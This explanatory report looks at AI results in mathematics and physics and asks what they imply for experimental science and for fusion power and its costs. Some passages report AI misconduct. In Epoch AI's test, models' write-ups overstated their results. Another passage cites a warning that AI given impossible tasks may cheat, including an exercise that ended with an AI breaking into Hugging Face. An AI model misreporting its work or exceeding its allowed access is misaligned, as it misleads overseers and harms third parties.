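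Five physicists and mathematicians examined the proof at OpenAI's request. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can determine whether such a proof is valid, but that it is harder to determine whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's first version was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers devised stronger tests, which the work passed, and criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting earlier research.

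This took the Yang–Mills committee up to a month, whereas the Lean volunteers needed a day for a far longer proof. The main difference was that specialists had agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it. The committee had to compare OpenAI's definitions with standard usage in physics and mathematics.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

Physicists spend much of their time on calculations far smaller than a prize problem. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 well-defined research calculations with unpublished answers. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3, though only the final answers were scored. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of the model's answers were first marked wrong because they differed from human solutions that turned out to contain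 errors.

The scoring covered only final answers, so it doesn't show whether each derivation was sound, though a model could hardly guess 49 answers of this kind. A larger limitation is that the physicists had already chosen the questions and made them precise, and choosing them can take longer than the calculation.

These calculations and the three famous problems each began with a clear question, and people could check the answers without building anything or waiting for natural processes. Checking the Yang–Mills proof, for example, didn't require a particle accelerator, because the proof concerns whether the theory is consistent, and experimenters had already tested the theory's predictions. The prize problems are also worded to rule out easy solutions. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. Mathematicians have sometimes forced odd behaviour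 by imagining awkward outside forces on the fluid, but the prize version allows only smooth forces, as Quanta Magazine explains.

### Research without a fixed answer

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, set a less definite task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a method for training AI as good as one people had recently devised. Neither model had been exposed to the human method. Epoch AI let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and scored them by how much of the human method's improvement they achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability to invent.

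Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering themselves. Those researchers then judged the results as research and rejected both. Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have answered a question themselves may be hard to please. But specialists judge most science this way, and code that worked was not enough to satisfy them.

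Both tests may already be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues published in July and Epoch AI in early October, and Claude went from failing at the Riemann hypothesis to helping prove it in about three months. But they favoured AI in one respect, because the experiments ran on computers. A biologist or an engineer would also have had to wait for cells to grow or parts to arrive.

The cost of checking an answer varies enormously from one kind of question to another.

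| Question | What a check takes |
|---|---|
| Is a formal proof valid? | A computer, for about a day in the largest case so far |
| Is the theorem the one announced? | Specialists, for between a day and a month |
| Does a new way of training AI work? | Experiments on computers, at a cost of up to thousands of dollars or more |
| Is an answer to an open research question any good? | The judgement of people who know the field |
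| Does a drug help patients? | Clinical trials lasting years |
| Does a new kind of power station run reliably? | Building one and operating it for years |

### Does success in mathematics carry over to laboratories and factories?

One view is that the 2026 results show general ability that should carry over to other sciences. The results cover number theory, computing and physics, and Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who wrote that what he saw while working on the proof was "one dawn across science of something far greater".

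*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky says that until November, one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it to remain unproven until 2035. He concludes that the same methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

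Predictions about what AI cannot do have also been wrong. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic and was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He now admits he did not imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he still tells readers not to expect AI to soon settle P versus NP, the question of, roughly, whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow believes the problem needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own, though he gives no proof and has stopped predicting which theorems AI will prove next.

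The other view is that the results mainly show what AI can do when answers are easy to check, because it can make many attempts and discard the failures. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September with 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. That is about a hundred years of continuous work if every agent ran throughout. Developers can also train a model on mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is far harder to do with biology.

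Suppose that one in a thousand of an AI's proposals is right. A computer that checks one proposal a second will find a right one in about 17 minutes on average. A laboratory that runs ten week-long tests at a time will need about two years. If the laboratory's test also wrongly passes 1% of the bad proposals, it will produce about ten false successes for every real one, and the laboratory must repeat the work to tell them apart. Factories have a similar problem, because a process that works once may fail on the thousandth run.

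An AI may also pass a weak test without doing the job. *Yang-Mills Exists* warns that giving an AI a problem it cannot yet solve may lead it to cheat, and cites an impossible hacking exercise that ended with an AI breaking into the website Hugging Face. An AI has little room to cheat when a proof checker verifies its work on an agreed theorem, but much more when it is judged by a laboratory measurement that only roughly tracks what researchers want.

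Yudkowsky's own wording, "anything you can definitely test", fits this second view quite well. The two views differ mainly over how often an AI's first few attempts are right. If one proposal in ten were right instead of one in a thousand, the same laboratory would need only a week or two, and slow tests would matter much less. The famous proofs are weak evidence on this, because a proof found after a vast search looks the same as one found on the first try. The physics calculations are better evidence for general ability, because they cost less than $3 a problem, which leaves little room for a vast search. But those problems were short and precisely stated, and AI did badly on the longer, vaguer tasks set by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

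Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can take over much of the calculation, programming and theory in other sciences, but weak evidence that it can choose the right experiment when each one takes months. Outside mathematics, AI should do best where researchers have already made the measurements, as they had with the thousands of protein structures used to train AlphaFold.

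## Could superintelligence make fusion power work?

Fusion power would generate electricity from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they join, the reaction that powers the Sun. Since December 2022, a laboratory in California has repeatedly got more energy out of fusion fuel than its lasers delivered. But nobody has yet built a fusion machine that produces more electricity than it uses. A superintelligence could speed up work on designing such machines and controlling their fuel. It could do less about the obstacles that engineers can overcome only by building parts and running them for years.

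### The reaction and the triple product

Most fusion projects plan to burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei collide fast enough, they form a helium nucleus and a neutron, which together weigh about 0.4% less than the original pair. The missing mass becomes energy. The neutron carries away 80% of it and the helium nucleus carries the rest. Because nuclei repel one another, the fuel must be hotter than about 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons.

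As well as being hot, the plasma must be dense enough for nuclei to collide often, and it must hold its heat long enough for the reactions to keep it hot. Physicists measure how well it holds heat by the energy confinement time, which is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which the heat leaks out.

A short calculation combines the three requirements. Call the density n, the temperature T and the confinement time τ. The number of reactions per second rises with n², and between about 100 and 200 million °C it also rises roughly with T². The heat in the plasma is proportional to nT, so the plasma loses heat at a rate proportional to nT/τ. For the helium nuclei to replace the lost heat, n²T² must exceed some constant times nT/τ. Dividing both sides by nT gives the condition

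n × T × τ > about 3 × 10²¹

with density in particles per cubic metre, time in seconds and temperature in kiloelectronvolts, each worth about 11.6 million °C. The left-hand side is the triple product. A plasma at 15 kiloelectronvolts (about 170 million °C) with 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, some 250,000 times thinner than air, reaches the threshold if its confinement time is two seconds.

Magnetic machines aim for low-density plasmas that hold their heat for seconds. The main types are the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that drives a strong current through the plasma, and the stellarator, a ring that relies mainly on twisted external magnets. Laser fusion instead squeezes a tiny fuel capsule to enormous density for less than a billionth of a second. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, chart how experiments of all kinds have moved towards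 the threshold over the decades.

### Scientific gain and engineering gain

Scientific gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used mainly for nuclear weapons research, holds the record. Its beams heat the inside of a small metal can, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a fuel capsule, and the recoil crushes the fuel within. On 7 April 2025 the laser delivered 2.08 megajoules and the fuel released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). That yield was still the laboratory's record in March 2026.

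Engineering gain is the electricity a plant generates divided by the electricity it consumes. NIF has no generator, but its figures show how far apart the two gains can be. In the December 2022 shot, the laser drew 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity or more to deliver about two, as Kritcher (2023) reported in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*. The record shot used almost the same laser energy. If a power station turned 40% of that shot's 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy into electricity, it would recover about 3.4 megajoules. It would consume roughly a hundred times the electricity it produced, an engineering gain of about 0.01.

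More efficient lasers would close much of this gap. If a laser converted 10% of its electricity into light, and each target released 100 times the light energy it received, the engineering gain would be 0.1 × 100 × 0.4, or 4. The laser would also have to fire about ten times a second, all day, with a new target each time.

The same calculation applies to a magnetic machine. At a Q of 10, heating the plasma with 50 megawatts produces 500 megawatts of fusion power. If the heating equipment is 40% efficient, it draws 125 megawatts of electricity, while the fusion heat yields about 200. The engineering gain is therefore 1.6, not counting the electricity needed to run the pumps and cool the magnets. A Q of 30 would raise the gain to 4.8.

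| Machine | Heating delivered | Fusion output | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF, 2025 (laser) | 2.08 megajoules | 8.6 megajoules | 4.1 |
| JET, 1997 (tokamak) | 24 megawatts | 16 megawatts | 0.67 |
| ITER (tokamak, planned) | 50 megawatts | 500 megawatts | 10 |
| SPARC (tokamak, predicted) | About 13 megawatts | About 140 megawatts | About 11 |

NIF's history supports both sides of the argument about intelligence. In the early 1960s the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough for ignition. It took two million, as the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, and his colleagues learned what the simulation had left out through experiments with successive lasers.

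With the same laser delivering about two megajoules of light, better design raised the fusion energy released from 3.1 megajoules in December 2022 to 8.6 in April 2025. A new way of mixing other elements into the capsule wall helped, and a superintelligence might well have found it sooner. But *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) lists two shots with the new capsules and the same laser energy that released 5.0 and 8.6 megajoules. When almost identical shots differ that much, a designer has to fire more of them to learn why.

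By February 2026, damage to NIF's optics had forced the operators to cap the laser at 1.9 megajoules. Brunton, who directs the facility, wrote that the staff understood the damage and had working solutions, but that delayed funding had held up the repairs. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules, which he expects to produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy, should start operating in 2032. Even then, the engineering gain, calculated the same way, would be below 0.03.

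### Which obstacles wait on theory, tests or construction?

Of the obstacles to fusion power, **confinement** depends most on theory. Turbulence carries heat from the centre of a plasma to its edge, and it is hard to calculate because eddies smaller than a centimetre affect a plasma metres across. In 1982 physicists found that a plasma suddenly becomes calmer and holds its heat better once the heating passes a certain power. They could not explain how much power this took, so designers extrapolated from a formula fitted to existing machines. According to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026), physicists at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne published a model in 2026 that predicts this threshold. More intelligence could plausibly have solved the problem decades earlier.

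Theorists still need data from a plasma that mainly heats itself. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion power, so at a Q of 10 they supply twice as much heat as the external heating does. In JET's best shot, they supplied about an eighth as much as the external heating. No magnetic machine has yet reached the conditions that designers expect in a power station.

Solving the problem of **disruptions** mostly depends on tests. In a disruption, a tokamak's plasma loses its heat within thousandths of a second, and then its current. In ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, a disruption would release about 350 megajoules onto the walls, the energy of some 80 kilograms of TNT. Engineers plan to predict disruptions and to soften them by firing frozen pellets into the plasma. They have tried this on smaller machines, but they need a large one to test whether it works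 at full scale. Stellarators largely avoid the problem because they don't need a strong plasma current.

**Heat exhaust** needs both theory and tests. Escaping heat follows the magnetic field to a narrow strip of armoured wall called the divertor, which in ITER must withstand about 10 megawatts per square metre, or roughly 10,000 times the strength of bright sunlight. A narrower strip concentrates the heat more. Measurements on existing tokamaks suggest that the strip in ITER would be less than a millimetre wide, when traced back to the edge of the plasma. Chang and colleagues (2021), who combined supercomputer simulations with machine learning, predicted that it would be roughly six times as wide. Nobody will know which prediction is right until a machine like ITER runs at full current.

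Engineers have yet to finish the facility needed to test **neutron damage**. Neutrons knock atoms in the reactor walls out of place and create helium bubbles that make steel brittle. Fission reactors can reproduce only part of this damage because most of their neutrons have far less energy. Europe is therefore building IFMIF-DONES, an accelerator near Granada in Spain, which is due to start bombarding small samples with neutrons of about the right energy in the mid-2030s. Each sample needs years in the beam to receive the dose that a reactor wall would. An AI could reduce the number of rounds of testing by choosing better alloys to test, but each round would take just as long.

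A fusion plant would have to make its own tritium fuel, but nobody has yet run a complete **tritium breeding** system in one. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity would burn about 140 kilograms a year, while the world's civilian stock is around 25 to 30 kilograms, most of it from Canadian fission reactors. Designers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons strike it. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons miss the lithium, so the blanket must also contain beryllium or lead to multiply them. Calculations suggest the blanket would make a few per cent more tritium than the plant burns, but leaks or tritium trapped in the walls could use up that surplus.

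Neutrons from the fusion reaction make the inside of the machine radioactive, so robots must do the maintenance, replacing parts weighing many tonnes through narrow openings. A plant that runs for a year and then closes for a year of repairs sells half as much electricity as one that never stops. Better robots, perhaps controlled by AI, could shorten the closures, but operators will have to build a plant and run it for a long time to learn how often parts fail.

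### What AI has done for plasma control

Plasma control suits AI because engineers can train a controller in a simulator and then test it in an experiment lasting seconds. In 2022 Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and EPFL, described a neural network that ran the magnets of EPFL's TCV tokamak. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The network read about 90 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held plasmas in several shapes, and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Engineers normally design a set of controllers by hand for each new shape, so the method saved skilled labour. The network controlled the plasma's position, shape and current, but not its turbulence or heat loss.

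In 2023 Tracey and colleagues at DeepMind improved the method, cutting errors in the plasma's shape by up to 65% and training time by a factor of three or more.

In 2024, Seo and colleagues used neural networks to avoid an instability in the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Magnetic field lines in a tokamak can tear and rejoin, which lets heat escape and may cause a disruption. The team trained one network on past experiments to estimate the risk of tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second network then adjusted the heating beams and the shape of the plasma to keep the risk low and the pressure high. The controller kept the plasma stable in conditions where tearing had occurred in a comparison run with conventional control. The team tested it in a handful of runs on one machine, and a power station would need to keep its plasma stable for months at a time.

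The method also needs examples of failure. DIII-D can tolerate many disruptions, but ITER very few, because one could damage it. In 2019, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training a network on data from DIII-D and using it to predict disruptions on the larger JET. Its predictions improved when they added a little JET data to the training, which suggests that predicting disruptions on a new machine would still require some examples from that machine.

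Since then AI developers have moved from controlling existing machines to preparing for new ones. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company building the SPARC tokamak. Google has also invested in the company and agreed to buy power from its first planned station, so it isn't a neutral judge of the results. The partners use TORAX, a DeepMind simulator that tracks the heat, particles and current in a plasma. TORAX can calculate how the outcome changes with each setting, so an optimisation program can improve many settings together. The partners plan to simulate millions of runs before SPARC operates, and to train controllers that move the exhaust heat around so no part of the wall gets too hot.

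Commonwealth Fusion Systems also worked with two US government laboratories on HEAT-ML, a neural network that finds which parts of SPARC's wall lie in the magnetic shadow of other parts and so escape the worst heat. It takes milliseconds, while the program it approximates takes about 30 minutes. This makes one step in the design of one component several hundred thousand times faster. None of this work has yet been tested on a real SPARC plasma, and its value depends on how closely the simulations match the machine.

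### Grad's conjecture

The most publicised link between AI and fusion in 2026 concerned a mathematical question about the shape of magnetic fields. A plasma pushes outwards, and in a working machine the magnetic field pushes back equally hard at every point. Writing B for the field and p for the pressure, physicists express this as

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p

where the left side is the magnetic force and the right side is the rate at which the pressure changes from place to place. It follows that each field line stays on a surface of constant pressure. For good confinement these surfaces should form rings nested one inside another, with the highest pressure in the middle.

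Such solutions are easy to find for an ideal tokamak because it looks the same all the way round the ring, but a stellarator lacks that symmetry. On some of its surfaces, field lines join up with themselves after a whole number of circuits, and each closed line must meet an extra condition for the forces to balance. These surfaces can lie arbitrarily close together, which seemed to prevent the pressure from changing smoothly. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad therefore conjectured that smooth solutions with varying pressure exist only in symmetric cases. He later restated this as the claim that no smoothly varying family of non-symmetric solutions exists.

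Javier Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician who had tested AlphaEvolve, refuted the conjecture with two colleagues in September 2026. *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) starts from a known solution in a straight tube whose oval cross-section tilts back and forth along its length. It then shows that a large number N of identical pieces can bend into a closed ring while the surfaces stay nested and the field stays smooth. The ring's only symmetry is that it looks the same after 1/N of a full turn, which is not one of the symmetries Grad allowed.

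The three mathematicians set up the problem in July and wrote a detailed roadmap for the proof. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 to fill in technical details, help with calculations and comment on parts of the plan that were too vague. The models also wrote a version in Lean, the proof-checking language, under continuous guidance. AI probably saved the mathematicians a great deal of time on a proof of well over a hundred pages, although the strategy came from people.

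In their solutions, the field lines circle only the short way round the ring and the field vanishes along its centre, unlike in a practical stellarator. Matt Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, soon found solutions whose field lines travel both the short way and the long way round (Landreman, 2026, *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*). He used GPT-6 Astra Pro to find them and checked every equation by hand.

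One of Landreman's two families starts with a symmetric ring of a kind known since the 1960s. He stretches it in one horizontal direction by a factor of √(1 + ε) and squeezes it in the other by √(1 − ε), or about 1.22 and 0.71 when ε is 0.5. Stretching a field usually upsets the balance of forces, but in this ring the pull from the tension in the field lines grows in direct proportion to distance from the centre. Stretching preserves that proportion, so the pressure can adjust to restore the balance. Anyone with enough calculus can check the result by putting the formulas into the equation, whereas the earlier proof shows that solutions exist without giving a complete formula for them.

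Google DeepMind came third. In *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*, Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) gave a small team of Gemini 4 agents Landreman's paper and a list of its open questions. Within hours, the agents proposed promising solutions that also lacked stellarator symmetry, which leaves a stellarator's field pattern unchanged when the machine is turned upside down. The human researchers, including Landreman, chose the problem, steered the agents and rederived every step themselves. They also used Gemini 4 Argon to draft parts of the paper and write code to check it.

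The 59-year-old conjecture had already been disproved when Gemini began, and the agents took a few hours to extend a solution that Landreman had found with a rival company's model. Some headlines nevertheless credited Gemini with disproving the conjecture in hours. One version of the headline for Udinmwen (2026), *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, made this claim and began "It's over, AI won". The Spanish headline of Qué!'s *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear* (2026) made the same claim, although the summary beneath it mentioned that people had verified each step.

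Landreman describes modest uses for the work. He writes that for stellarators it is "reassuring to know with certainty" that strongly asymmetric solutions with perfect surfaces exist in principle. He also expects his formulas to be useful for testing programs that calculate stellarator fields, since a programmer can measure a program's error by comparing its output with an exact answer. Issan and colleagues extended these tests to fields without the upside-down symmetry, for which programs need twice as many numbers. Landreman consults for Type One Energy, a company developing stellarators, so he has no obvious reason to play down the work.

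Engineers designed stellarators without the answer, using programs that assume nested magnetic surfaces and look for the closest fit. Wendelstein 7-X, a large German stellarator, has operated since 2015, and early measurements without plasma found its magnetic surfaces accurate to better than one part in 100,000. An exact solution also doesn't establish that a plasma would be stable, that turbulence would be low or that anyone could build the magnets.

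Researchers have continued to extend the results. *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026) gives formulas for fields that repeat any number of times around the ring. Landreman's fields repeat twice, while Wendelstein 7-X's repeats five times. *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (De Lacy and Sato, 2026) constructs a solution with no symmetry. Landreman's paper left open a question closer to engineering, which is whether exact solutions can have quasisymmetry, a hidden regularity in the strength of the field that stops fast particles from drifting out. Designers already come very close to quasisymmetry with numerical methods, so an exact solution would again mainly bring certainty and better tests.

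### SPARC, ITER and Helion

Of the large tokamaks, SPARC is the closest to testing scientific gain. It is much smaller than ITER because its magnets use a newer superconductor and produce a field of about 12 tesla at the centre of the plasma, compared with 5.3 for ITER. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field, so SPARC's stronger field increases it by a factor of nearly 30. That field became possible because manufacturers learned to make long superconducting tapes, rather than because of a new idea in plasma physics.

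Commonwealth Fusion Systems' chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in August 2026 that SPARC was about 80% complete. The remaining fifth includes connecting and testing systems that have never run together. In 2020 the designers expected SPARC to start in 2025, but at the beginning of 2026 the company was aiming for 2027. The designers published SPARC's physics in a series of journal papers in 2020, with a predicted Q of about 11 and a more cautious goal of at least 2, so independent physicists could examine the case for it early. SPARC will run in pulses of about ten seconds, with no lithium blanket and no generator. The company plans to include both in ARC, a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia that it hopes to open in the early 2030s.

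ITER has slipped much further. When its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. In 2016 they moved that to 2025, with deuterium–tritium operation in 2035. A plan announced in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039. Some of the latest delay came from the pandemic, and some from having to remove and repair cracked cooling pipes and vacuum vessel sections that did not match well enough to weld. Better plasma theory would not have prevented either fault. Closer inspection in the factories might have caught them sooner, and AI could help with that.

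Helion, the company behind Sam Altman's remark that fusion would soon work, has the boldest schedule. It fires two rings of plasma at each other, compresses them with magnets and aims to collect electricity directly as the expanding plasma pushes back on the magnetic field. If it recovers most of the energy it puts in, it can work with a lower scientific gain than a plant that boils water. It plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, which releases fewer neutrons than deuterium and tritium but needs a much hotter plasma.

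In 2021 Helion said that its seventh prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it only began operating around the end of that year. In February 2026 Helion announced that it had fused deuterium and tritium in Polaris and reached 150 million °C. Temperature is only one factor in the triple product, and the result did not show that Polaris could produce net electricity. Helion has nevertheless contracted to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant in Washington state by 2028, and started work on the site in 2025.

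Daniel Jassby, who spent his career at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, complained in *Voodoo Fusion Energy* (2019) that companies were promising power stations although their machines had produced few or no fusion neutrons. Helion's deuterium–tritium results answer part of that complaint, but not his broader objection to all such projects, which is that a plant must power its own equipment, replace its tritium and withstand damage from its own neutrons before it can sell any electricity. A US National Academies panel was more hopeful, and in 2021 it urged the government and industry to aim for a pilot plant producing net electricity between 2035 and 2040. Even this range deserves caution, because fusion projects have missed so many earlier dates.

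### How much time could a superintelligence save?

Superintelligence could probably help most with stellarators. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the shape of the magnets, which designers do on computers. A good shape avoids disruptions and can reduce turbulence. A superintelligence could search far more designs than people have, and could look for magnets that are easy to manufacture as well as good at holding plasma. Ease of manufacture matters because stellarators have been hard to build. The US government cancelled one at Princeton in 2008, after the cost of making and fitting its twisted coils to within a millimetre or two had risen sharply. Wendelstein 7-X took more than a million hours of assembly work.

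If a superintelligence could reliably predict turbulence, exhaust and disruptions, a company might also be able to skip an experimental machine between SPARC and a commercial plant, saving most of a decade. Nuckolls's estimate of 1,000 joules shows the danger of trusting such predictions untested, but modern simulations are far better than his, and an AI could check its simulations against results from SPARC.

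Instead of waiting for a slow test to prove that a wall will last 20 years, engineers can sometimes design the plant so that the wall is replaced every year or two. The original design for ARC does this, with magnets that can be taken apart so that a crane can lift out the whole inner vessel. The materials then only have to survive a much smaller dose of neutrons, but the plant has to close more often and produces more radioactive scrap. A superintelligence might find many trade-offs like this, which is the best reason to think that fusion could arrive sooner than a list of its obstacles suggests.

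Construction time would still limit how soon a fusion power station could start. Commonwealth Fusion Systems began work on the SPARC site in 2021, so the machine will have taken about six years if it starts in 2027. If a superintelligence produced a perfect design for a power station in 2028, and builders worked at the same pace, the station would start up in about 2034. Builders twice as fast could finish in 2031 if the magnets, steel and permits arrived in time. Both dates are earlier than the National Academies' range, and both assume that the first station works without major changes. Its owners would then need several more years of operation to learn how reliably it runs. Even if it worked perfectly, its electricity could cost more than electricity from other sources.

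## Would working fusion mean cheap energy and a stable climate?

A fusion plant would burn very little fuel. A 1,000-megawatt plant would need about 90 kilograms of deuterium a year, which chemists can extract cheaply from water, plus tritium that it would breed from lithium. But its owners would still have to repay the cost of building it, which is also why electricity from wind and solar farms isn't free even though they need no fuel.

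### Where the money goes

Energy analysts compare power stations by levelised cost, the average cost per unit of electricity over a station's lifetime, including construction and finance. The usual unit is the megawatt-hour, which an average American home uses in about five weeks.

Suppose a plant costs $6,000 for each kilowatt it can generate, and its owners borrow the money at 8% a year and repay it in equal instalments over 30 years. For every dollar borrowed at an interest rate r over n years, the yearly payment is

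r × (1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

With r at 0.08 and n at 30, this comes to 8.88 cents, so the owners pay $533 a year for each kilowatt. If the plant runs 90% of the time, each kilowatt produces 7.88 megawatt-hours a year. That works out to about $68 per megawatt-hour, before staff, repairs or fuel.

| Construction cost per kilowatt | 4% interest | 8% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $22 | $34 | $47 |
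| $6,000 | $44 | $68 | $94 |
| $12,600 | $92 | $142 | $198 |

Halving the interest rate from 8% to 4% saves about as much as cutting the construction cost by a third. The table understates the plant's cost because it assumes that the plant opens on the day the owners borrow the money. If construction takes six years and spending is spread evenly, interest before opening adds about a quarter to the construction cost and raises the $68 to about $86.

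Long closures are just as expensive. If the plant runs only 45% of the time, its cost per megawatt-hour doubles to $135. *Fusion for high-value heat production* (2025) cites studies in which unplanned outages limit or even destroy the value of a fusion plant.

Fuel makes up very little of the estimated cost of fusion power. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 studies of fusion costs published between 1975 and 2024. Its central estimate for the tenth magnetic fusion plant of a given design is $115 per megawatt-hour in 2018 dollars. Based on the paper's inputs, about $30 of that pays for operation and repairs, 12 cents for fuel, and the rest for construction and finance. Fuel prices also have little effect on the cost of fission power. The investment bank Lazard puts new American nuclear power at $175 to $255 per megawatt-hour, and in its *Levelized Cost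 of Energy+* (2026) a 25% change in the price of nuclear fuel changes that cost by only about $3.

### What would fusion cost, compared with other sources?

In the studies that Böhnlein and colleagues reviewed, the average estimated construction cost, before interest, is about $12,600 per kilowatt for the first magnetic fusion plant and $6,100 for the tenth. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 30% since 2018, so these figures need adjusting for inflation before being compared with Lazard's.

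| New power station | Cost per megawatt-hour, without subsidy |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | $37–99 |
| Solar farm | $40–98 |
| Gas (combined cycle) | $51–129 |
| Solar farm with storage | $61–156 |
| Nuclear fission | $175–255 |
| Fusion, tenth magnetic plant | About $150 |
| Fusion, first magnetic plant | About $270 |

The top five rows are Lazard's American figures for 2026. The fusion rows are the central estimates of Böhnlein and colleagues, raised by 30%.

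The fusion estimates are much weaker than the others because they are for plants that nobody has built. Böhnlein and colleagues think they are too optimistic, since they put the cost of fusion below that of recent fission plants even though a fusion plant is more complicated. The estimates also leave out the costs of handling waste and dismantling the plant. But most of the studies date from 1985 to 2015, before companies could design compact machines around the newer superconducting magnets. If those magnets allow a much smaller plant, the older estimates could be too high.

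Lazard's figure for fission also has a weakness, because it comes from a single project, the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which ran years late and far over budget. In *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects electricity from advanced nuclear plants opening in 2031 to cost $88 per megawatt-hour after tax credits. It puts solar at $58, onshore wind at $57 and solar with batteries at $94.

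The EIA also warns against ranking power stations by levelised cost alone. In its projection, solar and onshore wind cost almost the same in 2031, yet power companies build far more wind that year. This is probably because wind power is worth more to the grid in some regions. The projection's solar hybrid plants have batteries that last four hours, which is enough for an evening but not for a cloudy, windless week in winter. A reliable fusion plant could run through such a week, and a grid that relied mostly on wind and solar might pay well for that.

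*The Role of Fusion Energy in a Decarbonized Electricity System*, a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the best economic argument for fusion. According to MIT, it found that fusion could cut the global cost of decarbonising by trillions of dollars under some conditions. Those conditions include fusion's own cost and performance, so the study shows what cheap fusion would be worth without showing that fusion will be cheap.

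### Learning rates

The fall from $12,600 to $6,100 is itself a forecast. A learning rate is the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its cumulative production doubles. If the first plant costs C and the learning rate is x, then after d doublings the cost is

C × (1 − x)^d

Going from one plant to ten takes about 3.3 doublings, so costs would halve only if the learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall with each doubling, were about 20%. For fission plants, the rate has been between 2% and 15%, depending on the country and the design, according to figures that Böhnlein and colleagues cite. In some countries, reactors became more expensive as more were built.

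| Learning rate | Cost of the tenth plant per kilowatt | Plants needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,600 | About 12,000 |
| 10% | $8,900 | About 96 |
| 20% | $6,000 | About 9 |

At a learning rate of 5%, electricity from the tenth plant would cost about $119 per megawatt-hour before running costs, on the same financial terms as the first example. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* reports that ETH Zurich researchers who looked for a realistic rate expect costs to fall more slowly than earlier studies did. Their first author, Lingxi Tang, described a large discrepancy between earlier assumptions and a sensible range. The optimists have some support from Vogtle, where the second reactor cost about 30% less than the first, according to industry experts who spoke to Lazard. But one pair of reactors on one site cannot establish a trend.

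Since the mid-1970s, the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time cumulative production has doubled. Production has doubled more than 20 times, and 20 doublings at that rate cut the cost by almost 99%. Factories now make more than a billion panels a year. A fusion industry that built 1,000 large plants would have gone through only ten doublings.

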